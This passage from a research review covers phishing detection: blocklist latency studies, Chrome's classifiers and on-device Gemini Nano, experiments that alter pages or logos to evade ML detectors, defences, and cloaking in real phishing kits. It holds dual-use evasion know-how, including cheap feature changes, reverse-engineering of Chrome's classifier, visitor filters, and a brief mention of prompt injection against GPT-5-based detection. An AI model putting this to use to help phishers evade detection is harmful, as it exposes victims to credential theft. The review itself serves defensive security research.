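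The recall figure also leaves out phishing pages that the system never scored. Google received almost 75 million addresses in those two weeks and skipped 27 million of them because of its limits on opening pages.

### Planting pages to time the blocklists

Researchers without access to Google's records can still check when a browser starts to warn about a page. In *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists*, Sheng, Wardman and colleagues (2009) tested eight toolbars on 191 phishing pages that were less than 30 minutes old. Most of the blocklists caught fewer than 20% of the pages at the first check, and between 47% and 83% twelve hours later. Much of this protection came too late, because 63% of the phishing campaigns lasted less than two hours. Two tools that also used heuristics (rules about suspicious properties of a page) caught significantly more at the start.

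Google happened to switch on its classifier in November 2008, between the two rounds of this study. Whittaker and colleagues conclude from the results that the classifier raised the blocklist's coverage during the first two hours of an attack by 150%, and that the list included 97% of the pages by the end of those two hours. This comparison comes closer than the August test to measuring what users gained. Still, the two rounds used different phishing pages, and other parts of Google's system may have changed between them.

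Researchers rarely know when a real phishing attack began, so for *PhishFarm*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues made harmless copies of PayPal's login page, with the company's permission. They put each copy on a new domain, reported it, and recorded when browsers began to block it. The main experiment, in July 2018, used 1,980 sites. Doupé, one of the researchers, said in the talk *Wild Wild Phish* that browsers blocked 49% of the sites that were open to every visitor, after an average of 126 minutes. They blocked 23% of the sites that used cloaking, after an average of 238 minutes.

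Blocking did not work properly in the mobile versions of Chrome, Safari and Firefox. Microsoft's Edge did best. According to the security company Sophos, the researchers attributed this to Edge's use of heuristics to judge new addresses immediately.

The 49% figure depends heavily on how the researchers reported the sites. They sent each organisation only some of the addresses, and Google and Microsoft did not share data with each other. A site that one company knew about could therefore remain unblocked in the other's browser.

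Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) removed most of this uncertainty in *PhishTime*. In six rounds between May and December 2019, they put up 2,862 sites and reported most of them to Google, the Anti-Phishing Working Group and several other organisations at once. Forty virtual machines then checked every site at least once every ten minutes for a week. The table shows the results for the simplest sites, which had no features for avoiding detection.

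| Browser | Blocklist | Share of sites blocked | Typical delay after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome and Safari, desktop | Google | 92.9% | 56 minutes |
| Firefox, desktop and mobile | Google | 92.9% | About 10 minutes longer |
| Edge, desktop | Microsoft SmartScreen | 93.2% | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Opera, desktop | Undisclosed suppliers | 60.5% | 55 minutes |
| Chrome and Safari, mobile | Google | 57.8% | Longer and very variable |
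| Opera, mobile | Undisclosed suppliers | 3.7% | Not measured |

*The paper's text gives SmartScreen's delay as 3 hours 47 minutes, but the median delays for its six rounds average an hour less.*

Google's list covered at least 98% of the desktop test sites in five of the six rounds but only 65% in September, a drop that the averages don't show. The researchers traced the drop to an apparent failure in PayPal's system for checking reported pages, which PayPal then repaired. In a separate experiment, Google listed 98% of sites reported only to the Anti-Phishing Working Group but 16% of those reported only to PayPal. Some of these sites were from the September round, so the failure probably lowered the 16% figure. Even so, a blocklist's coverage clearly depends on where a page is first reported as well as on the classifier.

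Google's classifier took about a minute to score a page in 2009, but in 2019 a page reported directly to Google typically stayed unblocked for almost an hour. The two systems are ten years apart, and outsiders can't tell what caused the delay. When victims reached the page through a link shortener, the delay rose to almost three hours. Oest and colleagues estimate that a delay that long can bring a phisher up to 20% more victims.

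Planted pages give exact times and certain labels, but they differ from real phishing in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The researchers used domains they had registered six months earlier, with random English words as names, so the sites lacked two common warning signs and may have been harder to detect. They also reported each site as soon as it went online, which may have led to faster detection. People may enter passwords on a real phishing page before anyone notices and reports it.

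### Counting victims before and after detection

Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured that earlier period in *Sunrise to Sunset*, working with a large financial company that *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) identifies as PayPal. Phishing pages often load images or scripts from the real company's servers, or send victims to the real site afterwards, so the company's records show when someone opened such a page and sometimes which customer it was.

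From October 2018 to September 2019, the researchers collected records of visits to 404,628 phishing addresses. The records include 4.8 million page loads by known customers. These loads probably came from closer to two million people, because the average victim loaded 2.4 pages, though the paper's summary reports 4.8 million victims. At least 7.4% of the known customers later had a fraudulent transaction on their account.

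The table gives the average timing for attacks that succeeded against at least one customer. "Detection" means that the page appeared in a feed of known phishing addresses.

| Event | Time relative to detection |
|---|---|
| First visit, probably the phisher testing the page | 9 hours 42 minutes before |
| First victim | 8 hours 44 minutes before |
| Browser warnings reach their full effect | About 7 hours after |
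| Last victim | 12 hours 26 minutes after |

By the time of detection, 63% of victims had already visited the page. Faster classification could do little for them unless someone also found the page sooner. User reports don't help much in finding pages sooner, since the first arrived on average 9.6 hours after the phishing emails started to go out.

Victims were also concentrated in a few attacks, with the largest 10% accounting for 89% of known customers' visits. A blocklist that missed only those attacks would cover 90% of attacks but just 11% of visits, so a figure like PhishTime's 92.9% of sites doesn't measure what share of victims a browser protects. Some of the largest attacks stayed online for months because the attackers moved them to new addresses on the same domain whenever a blocklist added the current one.

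Phones and tablets made up 63% of the visits. PhishTime, which covers part of the same period, found that the mobile versions of Chrome and Safari blocked far fewer sites than the desktop versions. Protection therefore seems to have been weakest on the devices that most victims used.

The results cover one company and only the pages that contacted its servers, which were about 39% of the known phishing sites imitating it. Careful phishers can avoid this contact by copying every file to their own server. Their attacks may last longer or reach more people before detection, but this method can't measure them.

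### A much lower figure from 2025

Lee and colleagues studied real phishing pages that imitated 1,654 brands. For five months, their program took new addresses from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's feed and opened each one every 30 minutes until it stopped responding. They then checked the 286,237 addresses against Google's blocklist.

Google's list contained only 18.4% of the phishing pages. The median delay before listing was 5.8 hours, and the average was 4.5 days because some pages took weeks. The average is uncertain, since the paper's separate averages for direct and redirected addresses combine to only about 3.8 days. The median is more useful, and it is slightly longer than the 5.5 hours that the typical phishing page stayed online after appearing in the feed. About 84% of the pages that Google listed were already offline when it listed them.

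The gap between 18.4% and PhishTime's 92.9% is too large to be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that Google may not have access to the Anti-Phishing Working Group's data. But in 2019, reporting test sites to that group alone got 98% of them onto Google's list, so either the sharing has since stopped or the gap has another cause.

One likely cause is that real phishing pages can go offline before a detector checks them. PhishTime's sites stayed online for a week, while half the pages that Google missed in the newer study lasted less than 2.7 hours. Real phishers also use cloaking, which the simplest PhishTime sites did not. The comparison may also have missed some listings, because Google merges similar addresses into patterns and a search for exact addresses would overlook pages that a pattern covers.

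The study used the downloadable version of the list and did not test whether Chrome itself would have shown a warning. It is therefore good evidence that downloaded blocklists miss much short-lived phishing, but weaker evidence about Chrome's current protection.

### Real-time checks and language models in Chrome

Chrome used to compare each address with a list stored on the device, which it refreshed every 30 to 60 minutes. In March 2024, Google (2024) announced that Chrome's Standard protection would check addresses in real time. According to 9to5Google, the browser first checks its stored addresses known to be safe and, if the address isn't there, consults the full list on Google's servers. SecurityWeek's *Chrome’s Standard Safe Browsing Now Has Real-Time URL Protection* reports that only people who had chosen the stricter Enhanced mode had real-time checks before.

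Google expected the change to block 25% more phishing attempts. It removes a delay of up to an hour between Google listing a page and the browser receiving that listing. It also helps devices that lack the resources to store the whole list, a limitation that may have contributed to the poor mobile results in PhishTime. It does not protect users during the hours before Google finds the page.

Whether an hour matters depends on how long phishing pages last. Google reported that malicious sites last less than ten minutes on average, while *7 Days Later* found a median of 5.5 hours. The figures are not directly comparable, because Google's covers malicious sites in general, and a page that vanishes within minutes may never reach a public feed. If such brief attacks are common, real-time checks could make a large difference, but only where Google has listed the page within those minutes.

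Since version 137, released in 2025, Chrome has also used Gemini Nano, a language model that runs on the user's device, to detect fake technical support sites. These sites claim that the visitor's computer has a virus and demand payment or remote access. Gemini Nano examines the page and produces signals that Safe Browsing uses to judge the site. In *Go behind the browser with Chrome’s new AI features*, Google announced plans to extend this to sites with fake virus alerts and fake giveaways.

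A model on the user's device analyzes the same page that the victim sees, which makes cloaking less useful, and it can classify pages that nobody has reported. But attackers can study the model on their own computers, as researchers have done with an older classifier in Chrome.

The size of the benefit is hard to judge. Google's *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams* describes Enhanced mode as keeping users "twice as safe" from phishing and other scams as Standard mode. If that means half as many scams get through, Enhanced mode could block 75% of them instead of 50%, or 95% instead of 90%. The earlier gain of 25% is also ambiguous, since it could mean a rise from 40% to 50% or from 76% to 95%. People who switch on Enhanced mode may also be more careful than others, in which case simply comparing the two groups would exaggerate the effect.

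Neither figure includes false alarms. These matter more for a model in the browser than they did for Google's classifier in 2009, because phishing pages make up a much smaller share of the pages the browser model checks, unless something else selects suspicious pages first.

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) now runs a blocklist-monitoring programme that grew out of PhishFarm. APWG's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring* reports that blocklist performance varies widely and that people who report phishing cannot see most of the conditions that affect it. Planted pages can show that a browser failed to block a site, but seldom whether the cause was a missed report, a classifier's mistake or a delay in updating the list.

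### How people respond to warnings

A detector protects people only if they heed its warnings. The early toolbar warnings that users explained away left the page usable, but modern browsers show the warning in place of the page. Whittaker and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Egelman, Cranor and Hong, which found that Firefox's phishing warning protected users when it appeared.

In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest and colleagues studied real attacks and calculated what share of the customers whose accounts were later misused had used a browser with built-in phishing warnings. This share fell to 72% of its earlier level one hour after detection and to 44% after two hours, and it stayed below 10% from the seventh hour onwards.

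The effect on people with protected browsers was probably even larger than these percentages suggest. About 90% of known customers' visits came from such browsers. Suppose that 90 of every 100 victims used one, and that warnings then saved 80 of those 90. The remaining 10 would make up half of the 20 victims left, so the share of victims with protected browsers would have fallen only from 90% to 50%.

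This is good evidence that most people obey a full-page warning about a phishing page. The comparison between browsers also accounts for spam filters and page removals, since these should affect both groups of users about equally. It can't distinguish people who ignored a warning from people who visited before their browser had the address on its blocklist, but together they must have been few by the seventh hour.

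The study covers only real phishing pages, so it doesn't measure how people react to false warnings. Whittaker and colleagues expected users to start ignoring warnings after too many false ones, but did not test this. A proper test would observe the same people before and after their browser wrongly blocked a site they trusted.

How often people see false warnings also depends on how many people visit the pages the detector gets wrong. In Google's August test, about one flagged page in 95 was a false alarm. If the 94 phishing pages each had 100 visitors and the legitimate page had 10,000, more than half of the warnings people saw would be false. Google's manual check of popular pages prevents such mistakes and helps users more than a small improvement in the classifier's precision would.

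## Experiments that alter pages to escape detection

Most of the error rates in the earlier sections come from pages that nobody had altered to fool the detector. In an evasion experiment, researchers alter phishing pages and count how many get past a detector. Results range from no measurable effect to every page getting through, largely because researchers assume attackers with very different abilities.

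### What the attacker knows and may change

A threat model states what the attacker knows and can do. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the detector's features and weights. In a black-box test, the attacker knows nothing about how the detector works but can often submit pages and see the results. A grey-box test falls in between, so the attacker may, for instance, know the features but not the weights. Black-box tests also differ in how much feedback they give. An attacker who sees the exact score after every change has a much easier task than one who sees only the verdict, or nothing at all.

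A threat model should also specify what the attacker may change. Deleting the password field from a fake login page might lower its phishing score, but the page could no longer collect passwords. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* that an altered photograph only has to look right and an altered malicious program only has to work, while a phishing page has to do both. If an experiment checks only the detector's verdict, a broken or unconvincing page can count as a success.

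Many experiments alter the row of numbers that the classifier receives instead of the page itself, and some of the resulting rows match no possible page. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, give the example of a row with an address length of zero. Features also depend on each other. Deleting a link, for example, changes both the number of links and the share that lead to other sites.

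Apruzzese and colleagues argue that tests on rows are valid for an attacker who can write directly into the detector's data, such as someone who has taken over the victim's device. But someone with that much control has easier ways to steal a password than a phishing page. For ordinary phishers, tests that change real pages are better evidence. In one of the datasets that Apruzzese and colleagues used, altering the rows defeated every detector that read only page code, while altering the pages themselves did much less damage.

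### The cheapest way past a classifier

Allagan and colleagues modelled the cost of evasion using the UCI benchmark, in which each of 30 features has the value −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or +1 (legitimate). Their attacker can only move features towards +1. Moving a feature one step has a cost of 1 if a phisher can change it within a day, 3 for features such as registration length, and 4 for features such as domain age and visitor traffic. Moving it two steps doubles the cost.

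A page's evasion cost is the lowest total cost of changes that make the classifier call it legitimate. A program finds it by trying every combination of feature values reachable at a cost of 1, then every combination at a cost of 2, and so on, until the classifier labels one legitimate. Thirty features with three values each allow about 200 trillion combinations, but the search typically takes 0.3 seconds because low-cost changes are usually enough.

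The fake page of the invented bank Northbank can serve as an example, with four features and invented weights. Its links, its form and the age of its domain all look suspicious (−1), but it has a valid certificate (+1). The log-odds that it is phishing are

*L* = −(2.0 × links + 0.8 × form + 1.5 × certificate + 2.0 × domain age)

and the classifier flags the page if *L* is above 0.

| Change | Cost | *L* | Verdict |
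|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +3.3 | Phishing |
| Links to neutral | 1 | +1.3 | Phishing |
| Form to neutral | 1 | +2.5 | Phishing |
| Links and form to neutral | 2 | +0.5 | Phishing |
| Form to legitimate | 2 | +1.7 | Phishing |
| Links to legitimate | 2 | −0.7 | Legitimate |
| Domain age to legitimate | 8 | −0.7 | Legitimate |

The page's evasion cost is 2. An older domain would lower the score just as much, but the phisher has no reason to wait for one.

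Allagan and colleagues trained four classifiers on three-quarters of the dataset and ran the search on 300 phishing pages that all four had caught.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Median evasion cost | Share of changes that fell on three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 2 | 96% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 2 | 84% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 2 | 89% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 2 | 82% |

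XGBoost made about half as many errors as logistic regression on unaltered pages, but the two had the same median evasion cost. A budget of 2 was enough for roughly three-quarters of the pages to evade detection, and a budget of 4 for about 97%.

The last column shows the three features that the search changed most often for each classifier. For gradient-boosted trees, these were the share of links that lead to other sites, the state of the certificate, and where the page's forms send their data. A phisher can change all three within a day.

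### The cost floor

Allagan and colleagues also prove a general result about the cheapest possible change. Suppose this change costs 1, and that for 60 of the 100 phishing pages a classifier catches, one such change is enough to get the page through. By definition, each of those 60 pages has an evasion cost of at most 1. At least 60% of the pages therefore have a cost of at most 1, and so the median can't be higher than 1. In general, if a share *α* of the caught pages can escape through a single change at the minimum cost *c*, then

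Pr(evasion cost ≤ *c*) ≥ *α*

The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so the result holds for logistic regression and for the largest neural network.

But *α* itself can differ between classifiers, so the result doesn't rule out a classifier that is harder to evade. It also doesn't explain the median of 2 in the table, because with all 30 features only 31% of pages escaped at a cost of 1, too few to determine the median. Four classifiers had that same measured median, which is evidence of a pattern but not proof. The result does explain the median of 1 in a test with seven easily changed features, where 62% of pages escaped at a cost of 1.

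A better model may not help when a fake page and a real one have the same feature values. After the phisher cleans up the links, the fake Northbank page has legitimate-looking links, a suspicious form, a valid certificate and a new domain. The page of a real florist who opened an online shop last month could have the same four values if its order form sends data to an outside payment company. Any classifier that uses only these features must classify both pages the same way, so it will either miss the fake or wrongly flag the florist, however it is trained. Separating them would take a new feature, such as whether the page shows the logo of a bank that doesn't own the address.

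This limit applies only where altered phishing pages exactly match legitimate ones. Exact matches are rarer with 30 features than with four, and a better model could still catch altered pages that only roughly resemble legitimate ones.

The measurements of evasion effort have other limits. The benchmark is old, and its features include PageRank, which Google no longer publishes. Dora and colleagues found many duplicates in it, which may have inflated the accuracy figures. Three-valued features are crude, because a single step can represent a trivial edit or a major one. The search also altered rows of data rather than actual pages, so some of the easiest evasions may not correspond to a working page.

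The costs are assumptions. When Allagan and colleagues doubled the cost of the easily changed features, the median rose from 2 to 4, so the number 2 has no meaning outside their scale. The three most-changed features stayed the same, so the finding that changes concentrate on a few easily changed features is more reliable. The search also lets the attacker test as many rows as necessary. A simpler search with only 50 attempts did slightly worse, and at a budget of 2 the share of pages that stayed detected rose by at most eight percentage points. But real phishers can also add signs of legitimacy, which this attacker can't, so some pages may be even easier to disguise.

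### Chrome's page classifiers

Besides its blocklist, Chrome has long included a classifier that runs on the user's computer. Three studies tested successive versions of it on real phishing pages.

*Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) reported the first of these experiments, on the phishing classifier in Google's Chrome browser. The classifier was then a logistic regression with 2,130 scoring rules based on a page's address, code and words. Chrome sent a page's address to Google for a further check only if the page scored above 0.5. Google had stored the features in scrambled form, but the researchers fully recovered 85% of the rules.

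Liang and colleagues then altered 100 phishing pages by either adding features that the classifier associated with legitimate pages or removing suspicious ones. Either change alone got all 100 pages past the classifier. A fake Chase Bank page, for example, went from a score of 0.9986 to 0.28 after additions and to 0.46 after removals. They report that Google's engineers had believed a phisher could not disguise a page this way while keeping it both useful and visually convincing. The additions disproved this because they were invisible to visitors.

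Lei and colleagues tested a later version on 3,000 phishing pages. It caught only 305, so about 90% passed without any alteration. After alteration, all 305 passed too, whether the attacker knew the rules and weights, only the rules, or neither. Screenshots of the altered pages matched the originals pixel for pixel. Even the attacker who knew neither could see the exact score after each change, which is realistic for a program that runs on the attacker's own computer but would be a generous assumption for a detector on a remote server.

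The researchers also tested the altered pages on TrafficLight, a browser extension from the security company Bitdefender. It had caught only 32 of the 305 original pages, so the sample for measuring evasion is small.

| What the attacker knew about Chrome's classifier | Altered pages that passed TrafficLight |
|---|---|
| Rules and weights | 0 of 32 |
| Rules only | 16 of 32 |
| Neither | 26 of 32 |

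The attacker with full knowledge was the least successful against TrafficLight. That attacker needed only a few precise changes to fool Chrome, and these affected little else. The attacker without that knowledge made more changes, some of which apparently affected features that TrafficLight also uses.

By 2023, Google had added a neural network that classifies a small screenshot of the page. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues collected 135 phishing pages that this network detected and made faint changes to their appearance, after which all 135 evaded it. Only 20 of them also needed changes to evade the older classifier.

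Because these changes were visible in principle, the researchers asked 23 computer science students to look for abnormal areas on altered and unaltered phishing pages. The students identified 34% of the altered pages and wrongly reported a problem on 33% of the unaltered ones. They were probably somewhat better at telling the pages apart than these similar figures suggest, since an altered page counted as identified only if they pointed to the right area. But unlike ordinary visitors, they had been told to look for flaws.

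Google can still blocklist a page that evades Chrome's in-browser classifier once someone reports it, so none of the three studies measured Chrome's protection as a whole.

### Cheap changes without access to the detector

The Chrome studies assume a phisher who is willing to reverse-engineer a classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that many would make the effort, since phishing pages are soon blocklisted and most attempts fail anyway. Their main attacker knows some of the features but can't submit pages to the detector or see its scores. This attacker makes a few easy changes to the page's address, its code or both.

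One study tested 18 detectors, one for each combination of two datasets, three learning methods and three sets of features, and repeated every test 50 times with different random selections of pages. It summarises the loss from realistic changes as 3–10%, but individual detectors varied more widely. On the δPhish dataset, recall fell from 86% to 36% for a logistic regression that used all the features, and from nearly 95% to about 80% for a random forest and a neural network. On the other dataset, Zenodo, the logistic regression again did badly, while the neural network lost only a little.

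The random forest on Zenodo showed no statistically significant loss (*p* = 0.22). Apruzzese and colleagues call such detectors immune, which is too strong, because a nonsignificant result doesn't prove there was no loss. Still, a large loss would almost certainly have shown up over 50 repetitions.

Some changes made pages easier to detect. One random forest that used only web addresses caught 56% of the original δPhish pages and about 84% of the altered ones. The attacker, working without feedback, had unknowingly made the addresses look more suspicious.

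Logistic regression was much easier to evade than the other methods here, while Allagan and colleagues found the same median cost for all four of their classifiers. The results are compatible because their search always finds the best change for each classifier, whereas a blind attacker may find changes that fool one classifier and not another. A better model may therefore help against careless phishers even if it does little against determined ones.

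### Altered logos

Most of these changes don't affect brand-comparison detectors, because they compare logos. In *It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me* (2024), Hao, Diwan and colleagues tested whether altered logos could fool such a detector and still look right to people. Their method, LogoMorph, changes the font of text logos and uses an image generator to redraw pictorial ones in a similar style. The altered Bank of America logo, for example, kept its colours and overall shape but had different stripes.

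The researchers covered 110 brands and examined 18 of them in detail, with PhishIntention as the main target. Fifteen of the 18 logos contained text, and for 11 of these the researchers found more than 100 fonts that got a page past the detector. For 17 of the 18 brands, 80% to 100% of the altered logos also got past Phishpedia, a detector the researchers had not designed them for.

Unlike Ji and colleagues, who also altered logos, Hao and colleagues tested theirs on users. The 150 participants recognised 59% of the altered phishing pages and 45% of the ordinary ones. The researchers describe 59% as barely better than a coin toss, but that also depends on how often people call legitimate pages phishing. The difference between the two rates is more informative, because it shows that the altered logos made people slightly more suspicious. A phisher who uses them to get past the detector therefore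 loses some victims.

Altering the logo could still benefit the phisher, even though it makes users more suspicious. Suppose a detector blocks 66% of ordinary phishing pages, which was PhishIntention's recall for listed brands in Ji and colleagues' comparison. If users then fail to recognise 55% of the rest, about 19 of every 100 pages deceive someone. If all the altered pages get through and users fail to recognise 41% of them, 41 of every 100 deceive someone, more than twice as many.

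### Newer tests of old and new detectors

Some detectors seemed to resist altered images only because earlier tests were too weak. *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors* (Roh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) re-examined PhishIntention and DynaPhish. The detectors' developers had altered their networks so that outputs changed in small steps, and they reported that almost no attacks then succeeded. But attacks that add faint noise to an image usually rely on the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's output, and the steps hide the gradient from standard attacks.

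Roh and colleagues adapted their attacks to this protection, and 84% to 96% of the attacks then succeeded against the individual networks. The complete systems' recall fell to between 3% and 33%. Most of these attacks were white-box, and the researchers allowed some changes that people might notice. The results are strong evidence that the earlier claims of robustness were wrong, but weaker evidence of how many victims such pages would deceive.

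Two tests from 2026 report much smaller losses. In *A Lightweight Hybrid MLP-Based Framework for Real-Time Phishing URL Detection* (2026), a small neural network that uses 16 features of an address kept a detection rate of at least 98.7% when a program applied common kinds of disguise to 5,000 addresses. The program made the same kinds of change regardless of how the detector responded, so the test measures how well the detector tolerates typical disguises. It did not search for the particular change that defeats the detector, as Allagan and colleagues did. The paper acknowledges that real attackers may use more sophisticated methods.

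*Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* tests SpecularNet, a detector that judges how a page's code is organised, on altered pages from SpacePhish. The detector lost some accuracy on the δPhish dataset, though its developers consider it robust overall. Apruzzese and colleagues designed the alterations before SpecularNet existed, so an attacker who targeted the features it uses might reduce its accuracy further.

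Prompt injection succeeded less often against GPT-5 than altered pages did against Chrome's classifiers, but this doesn't show that GPT-5 is harder to fool. Koide and colleagues made single attempts, while the researchers who tested Chrome chose their changes by watching the classifier's score.

### What defences gain and cost

The defence that follows most directly from the cost argument is to use features that are hard to fake. Allagan and colleagues tested this with eight features, mostly about domains and traffic. They also tried a "strict" version of the costs, in which a phisher can't make a new domain look fully established.

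| Features and costs | Accuracy of the four classifiers | Median evasion cost | Pages with no possible evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30, normal or strict costs | 92.7–96.5% | 2 | 0% |
| Eight mostly hard-to-fake, normal costs | 86.9–90.4% | 2 | 0% |
| Eight mostly hard-to-fake, strict costs | 86.9–90.4% | 2 | 0% for logistic regression, 17–19% for the others |
| Seven easily changed, normal costs | 86.2–87.1% | 1 | 0% |

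Only one of the eight features, the certificate, was easy to alter, and almost every evasion began by altering it. A single feature that is easy to alter can therefore undo much of the benefit of seven that are hard to alter. Even under the strict costs, the defence stopped fewer than a fifth of the evasions and reduced accuracy on unaltered pages by five or six percentage points.

Apruzzese and colleagues measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when it leaves out features that an attacker might change. A random forest that did not use addresses was unaffected by changes to them. But on unaltered Zenodo pages, its recall was five percentage points lower than with all the features, and its false positive rate was two points higher, an increase far too large for a browser filter.

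Another defence, adversarial training, adds altered pages to the training data with the correct label. In its full form, training looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

Σ max loss(*θ*, *x*ᵢ + *δ*, *y*ᵢ)

where the maximum is over all the changes *δ* that an attacker may make to page *x*ᵢ, and *y*ᵢ is the correct label. The classifier thus learns from the worst version of each page. This is slow, because the program has to search for new changes every time the weights move.

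Miao and colleagues retrained Chrome's image network on 50 of their 135 altered pages, and it then caught all of the other 85. They had made those 85 pages to fool the original network, so the result doesn't show how well the retrained one would detect pages altered to fool it. They also tried filtering fine detail out of the image before the network processed it, which restored detection for 92 of the 135 pages (68%). They don't report how often either defence wrongly flags legitimate pages. Roh and colleagues also found that blurring the screenshot made attacks less successful, without harming performance on unaltered pages.

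Lei and colleagues proposed comparing each new page's structure with recently caught phishing pages. Their program, Pelican, recognised all 915 altered test pages, but it had the original of every one for comparison, so this defence depends on someone having caught an earlier version. They also tried removing weak scoring rules from Chrome's classifier, which changed none of the verdicts on 305 phishing and 15,000 legitimate pages. For the highest-scoring pages, the average number of changes an attacker needed rose from about 1,330 to 3,015, but for pages just above the threshold it rose only from 212 to 221. Because a program makes the changes, even needing twice as many is only a small obstacle.

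Several detectors together can be harder to fool than one, depending on the rule for combining their results. PhishIntention raises an alarm only if all its checks flag the page, so an attacker needs to defeat just one of them. Suppose an attacker has an independent 30% chance of defeating each of three detectors. The chance of escaping is 66% (1 − 0.7³) if all three must flag the page to raise an alarm, but less than 3% (0.3³) if any one of them can raise it.

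The second arrangement also adds together the two detectors' false alarms. *DeltaPhish* (2017) describes a detector for phishing pages on hacked websites. Its code classifier caught more than 97% of phishing pages and flagged fewer than 0.5% of legitimate ones. If a second detector had the same false positive rate but flagged different legitimate pages, raising an alarm whenever either one did would double the rate to 1%. If 0.1% of pages were phishing, precision would fall from about 16% to 9%. *DeltaPhish* also tested several ways of combining classifiers and found a similar trade-off between security under attack and accuracy on ordinary pages.

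Changes that fool one kind of detector may not fool another. Hao and colleagues tested PhishIntention, which analyzes screenshots, on pages that other researchers had altered to fool classifiers of page code. PhishIntention missed only 27% of them, and it might have missed some of those even without the changes, since it also misses some ordinary phishing pages.

Keeping a classifier secret helps mainly by denying attackers feedback on their changes. Changes made without feedback usually did far less damage in SpacePhish than changes guided by feedback did to Chrome's classifiers, although the detectors also differed. But a classifier that runs inside a browser can't be kept secret. Liang and colleagues concluded that closing the source code or making it deliberately confusing would only slow attackers down, because they can always watch the program run on their own computers. A company can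 hide a classifier by running it on its servers, but then the browser has to send data about the pages people open, which reduces privacy and takes time.

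## Observations of how real phishers avoid detection

Experiments like those on Chrome's classifiers show how phishers could avoid detection, but not whether they do. Researchers have studied real phishers' methods mostly from phishing kits. A kit includes code that runs on the phisher's server, where visitors can't see it, such as the code that decides who is shown the phishing page. Other researchers have examined live pages that were hard for a detector to classify.

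Most of the evasion in phishing kits is cloaking, which shows harmless content to automated checkers and the fraudulent page to victims. Cloaking targets the crawler that collects pages, not the classifier that evaluates them.

### Visitor filters in phishing kits

*Inside a Phisher's Mind* (Oest, Safei and colleagues, 2018) examined 2,313 filter files, which set which visitors a web server turns away. The files came from 1,794 phishing kits that were live in the first half of 2016, and only 153 of them were distinct.

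| What the filter checks | Share of all files | Share of distinct files |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the visitor's network address is on a list of unwanted ones | 95% | 64% |
| The name registered for that network address | 39% | 50% |
| The page that the visitor came from | 25% | 31% |
| The browser or program that the visitor claims to use | 20% | 27% |
| Whether the visitor's network address is on a list of permitted ones | 0.4% | 3% |

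Google appeared 257 times in the distinct files, PayPal 96 times and the security company Bitdefender 81 times. Some phishers added comments about who owned an address, and one complained about a bot that copied pages too fast. These filters were almost certainly meant to keep security companies away.

The researchers could not measure how well the files kept security companies out. Most of the files were more than a year old when phishers used them, and some listed companies that no longer existed. A security company that had changed its network addresses in the meantime would not have been blocked.

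Duo's *Phish in a Barrel* reports similar filters in many of the 3,200 distinct kits that the security company found among 66,000 reported addresses. Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, give more precise figures for 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023:

- 600 kits (46%) blocked particular network addresses.
- 439 (34%) checked which browser or program the visitor claimed to use.
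- 312 (24%) looked up the visitor's internet provider and turned some away, such as any with "University" in its name.
- 284 (22%) had no evasion at all.

Copying was still common, with 126 of the kits containing identical filter files. Ousat and colleagues saw no important change in the methods over the period, but they warn that undetected kits may be more sophisticated.

The share of phishing kits with cloaking varies between studies. *PhishParrot* (2025) cites an analysis that found cloaking in 97% of kits (2,831 of 2,933), while at most 78% of the kits that Ousat and colleagues studied had any form of evasion. The two studies may have collected different kinds of kit or defined cloaking differently.

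Some filters also help phishers target particular victims. One kit in Ousat and colleagues' collection showed its page only to visitors from South Africa. This would suit a phisher targeting customers of South African banks, but it also hides the page from crawlers in other countries. Many kits also block virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a visitor's location, possibly because researchers use them or because the phisher wants victims from one country.

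### Why cloaking defeats an accurate classifier

A classifier can only classify the page it receives. If a phishing site sends the crawler a "404 Not Found" page, "not phishing" is the correct label for that page, and a better classifier would assign the same label.

If cloaked pages always pass, the share of phishing pages that the whole system catches is

overall recall = share of phishing pages that the crawler sees × recall on those pages

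Suppose a classifier catches 99% of the phishing pages it is given, but 30% of phishing sites hide their page from the crawler. Overall recall is then 0.7 × 0.99, or about 69%. A perfect classifier would raise it only to 70%, while a crawler that halved the share of hidden pages would raise it to 84%.

Measurements of blocklists can show how much cloaking reduces detection. In the PhishFarm experiment, for example, cloaking more than halved the share of phishing sites that browsers blocked. Laboratory tests can't show this loss, because they use only phishing pages that a crawler managed to save.

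Cloaking doesn't affect a classifier that reads only the address, and it is less useful against one that runs in the victim's browser.

### Checks that run in the visitor's browser

The filters described so far run on the phisher's server, which receives little more about a visitor than a network address and a claimed browser. Code in the page itself can collect more. *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities* (2025) explains that such code can check the visitor's processor and memory, wait for a human action, or call an outside bot-detection service. It also describes evasion as a selling point of phishing kits.

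In 2018, Oest, Safei and colleagues described filtering in the browser as an emerging technique that only the more sophisticated kits used. Researchers then built CrawlPhish, which automatically detects this kind of cloaking, and ran it on 112,005 phishing sites over 14 months in 2018 and 2019. According to *PhishParrot*, the share of sites with such cloaking rose from 23% to 34% during that time. Those figures should be minimums if some sites' server filters also blocked CrawlPhish.

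Phishers now commonly check visitors with a human-verification screen, or CAPTCHA. Dalton and colleagues, who collected pages until December 2025, report that phishing pages increasingly use CAPTCHAs for cloaking, but give no count. Legitimate sites use them too, so visitors are used to them and a classifier can't treat one as a clear sign of fraud. *From Past to Present* (2025), a survey of detection methods, adds that pop-up messages can serve the same purpose, because an automated visitor may not respond correctly.

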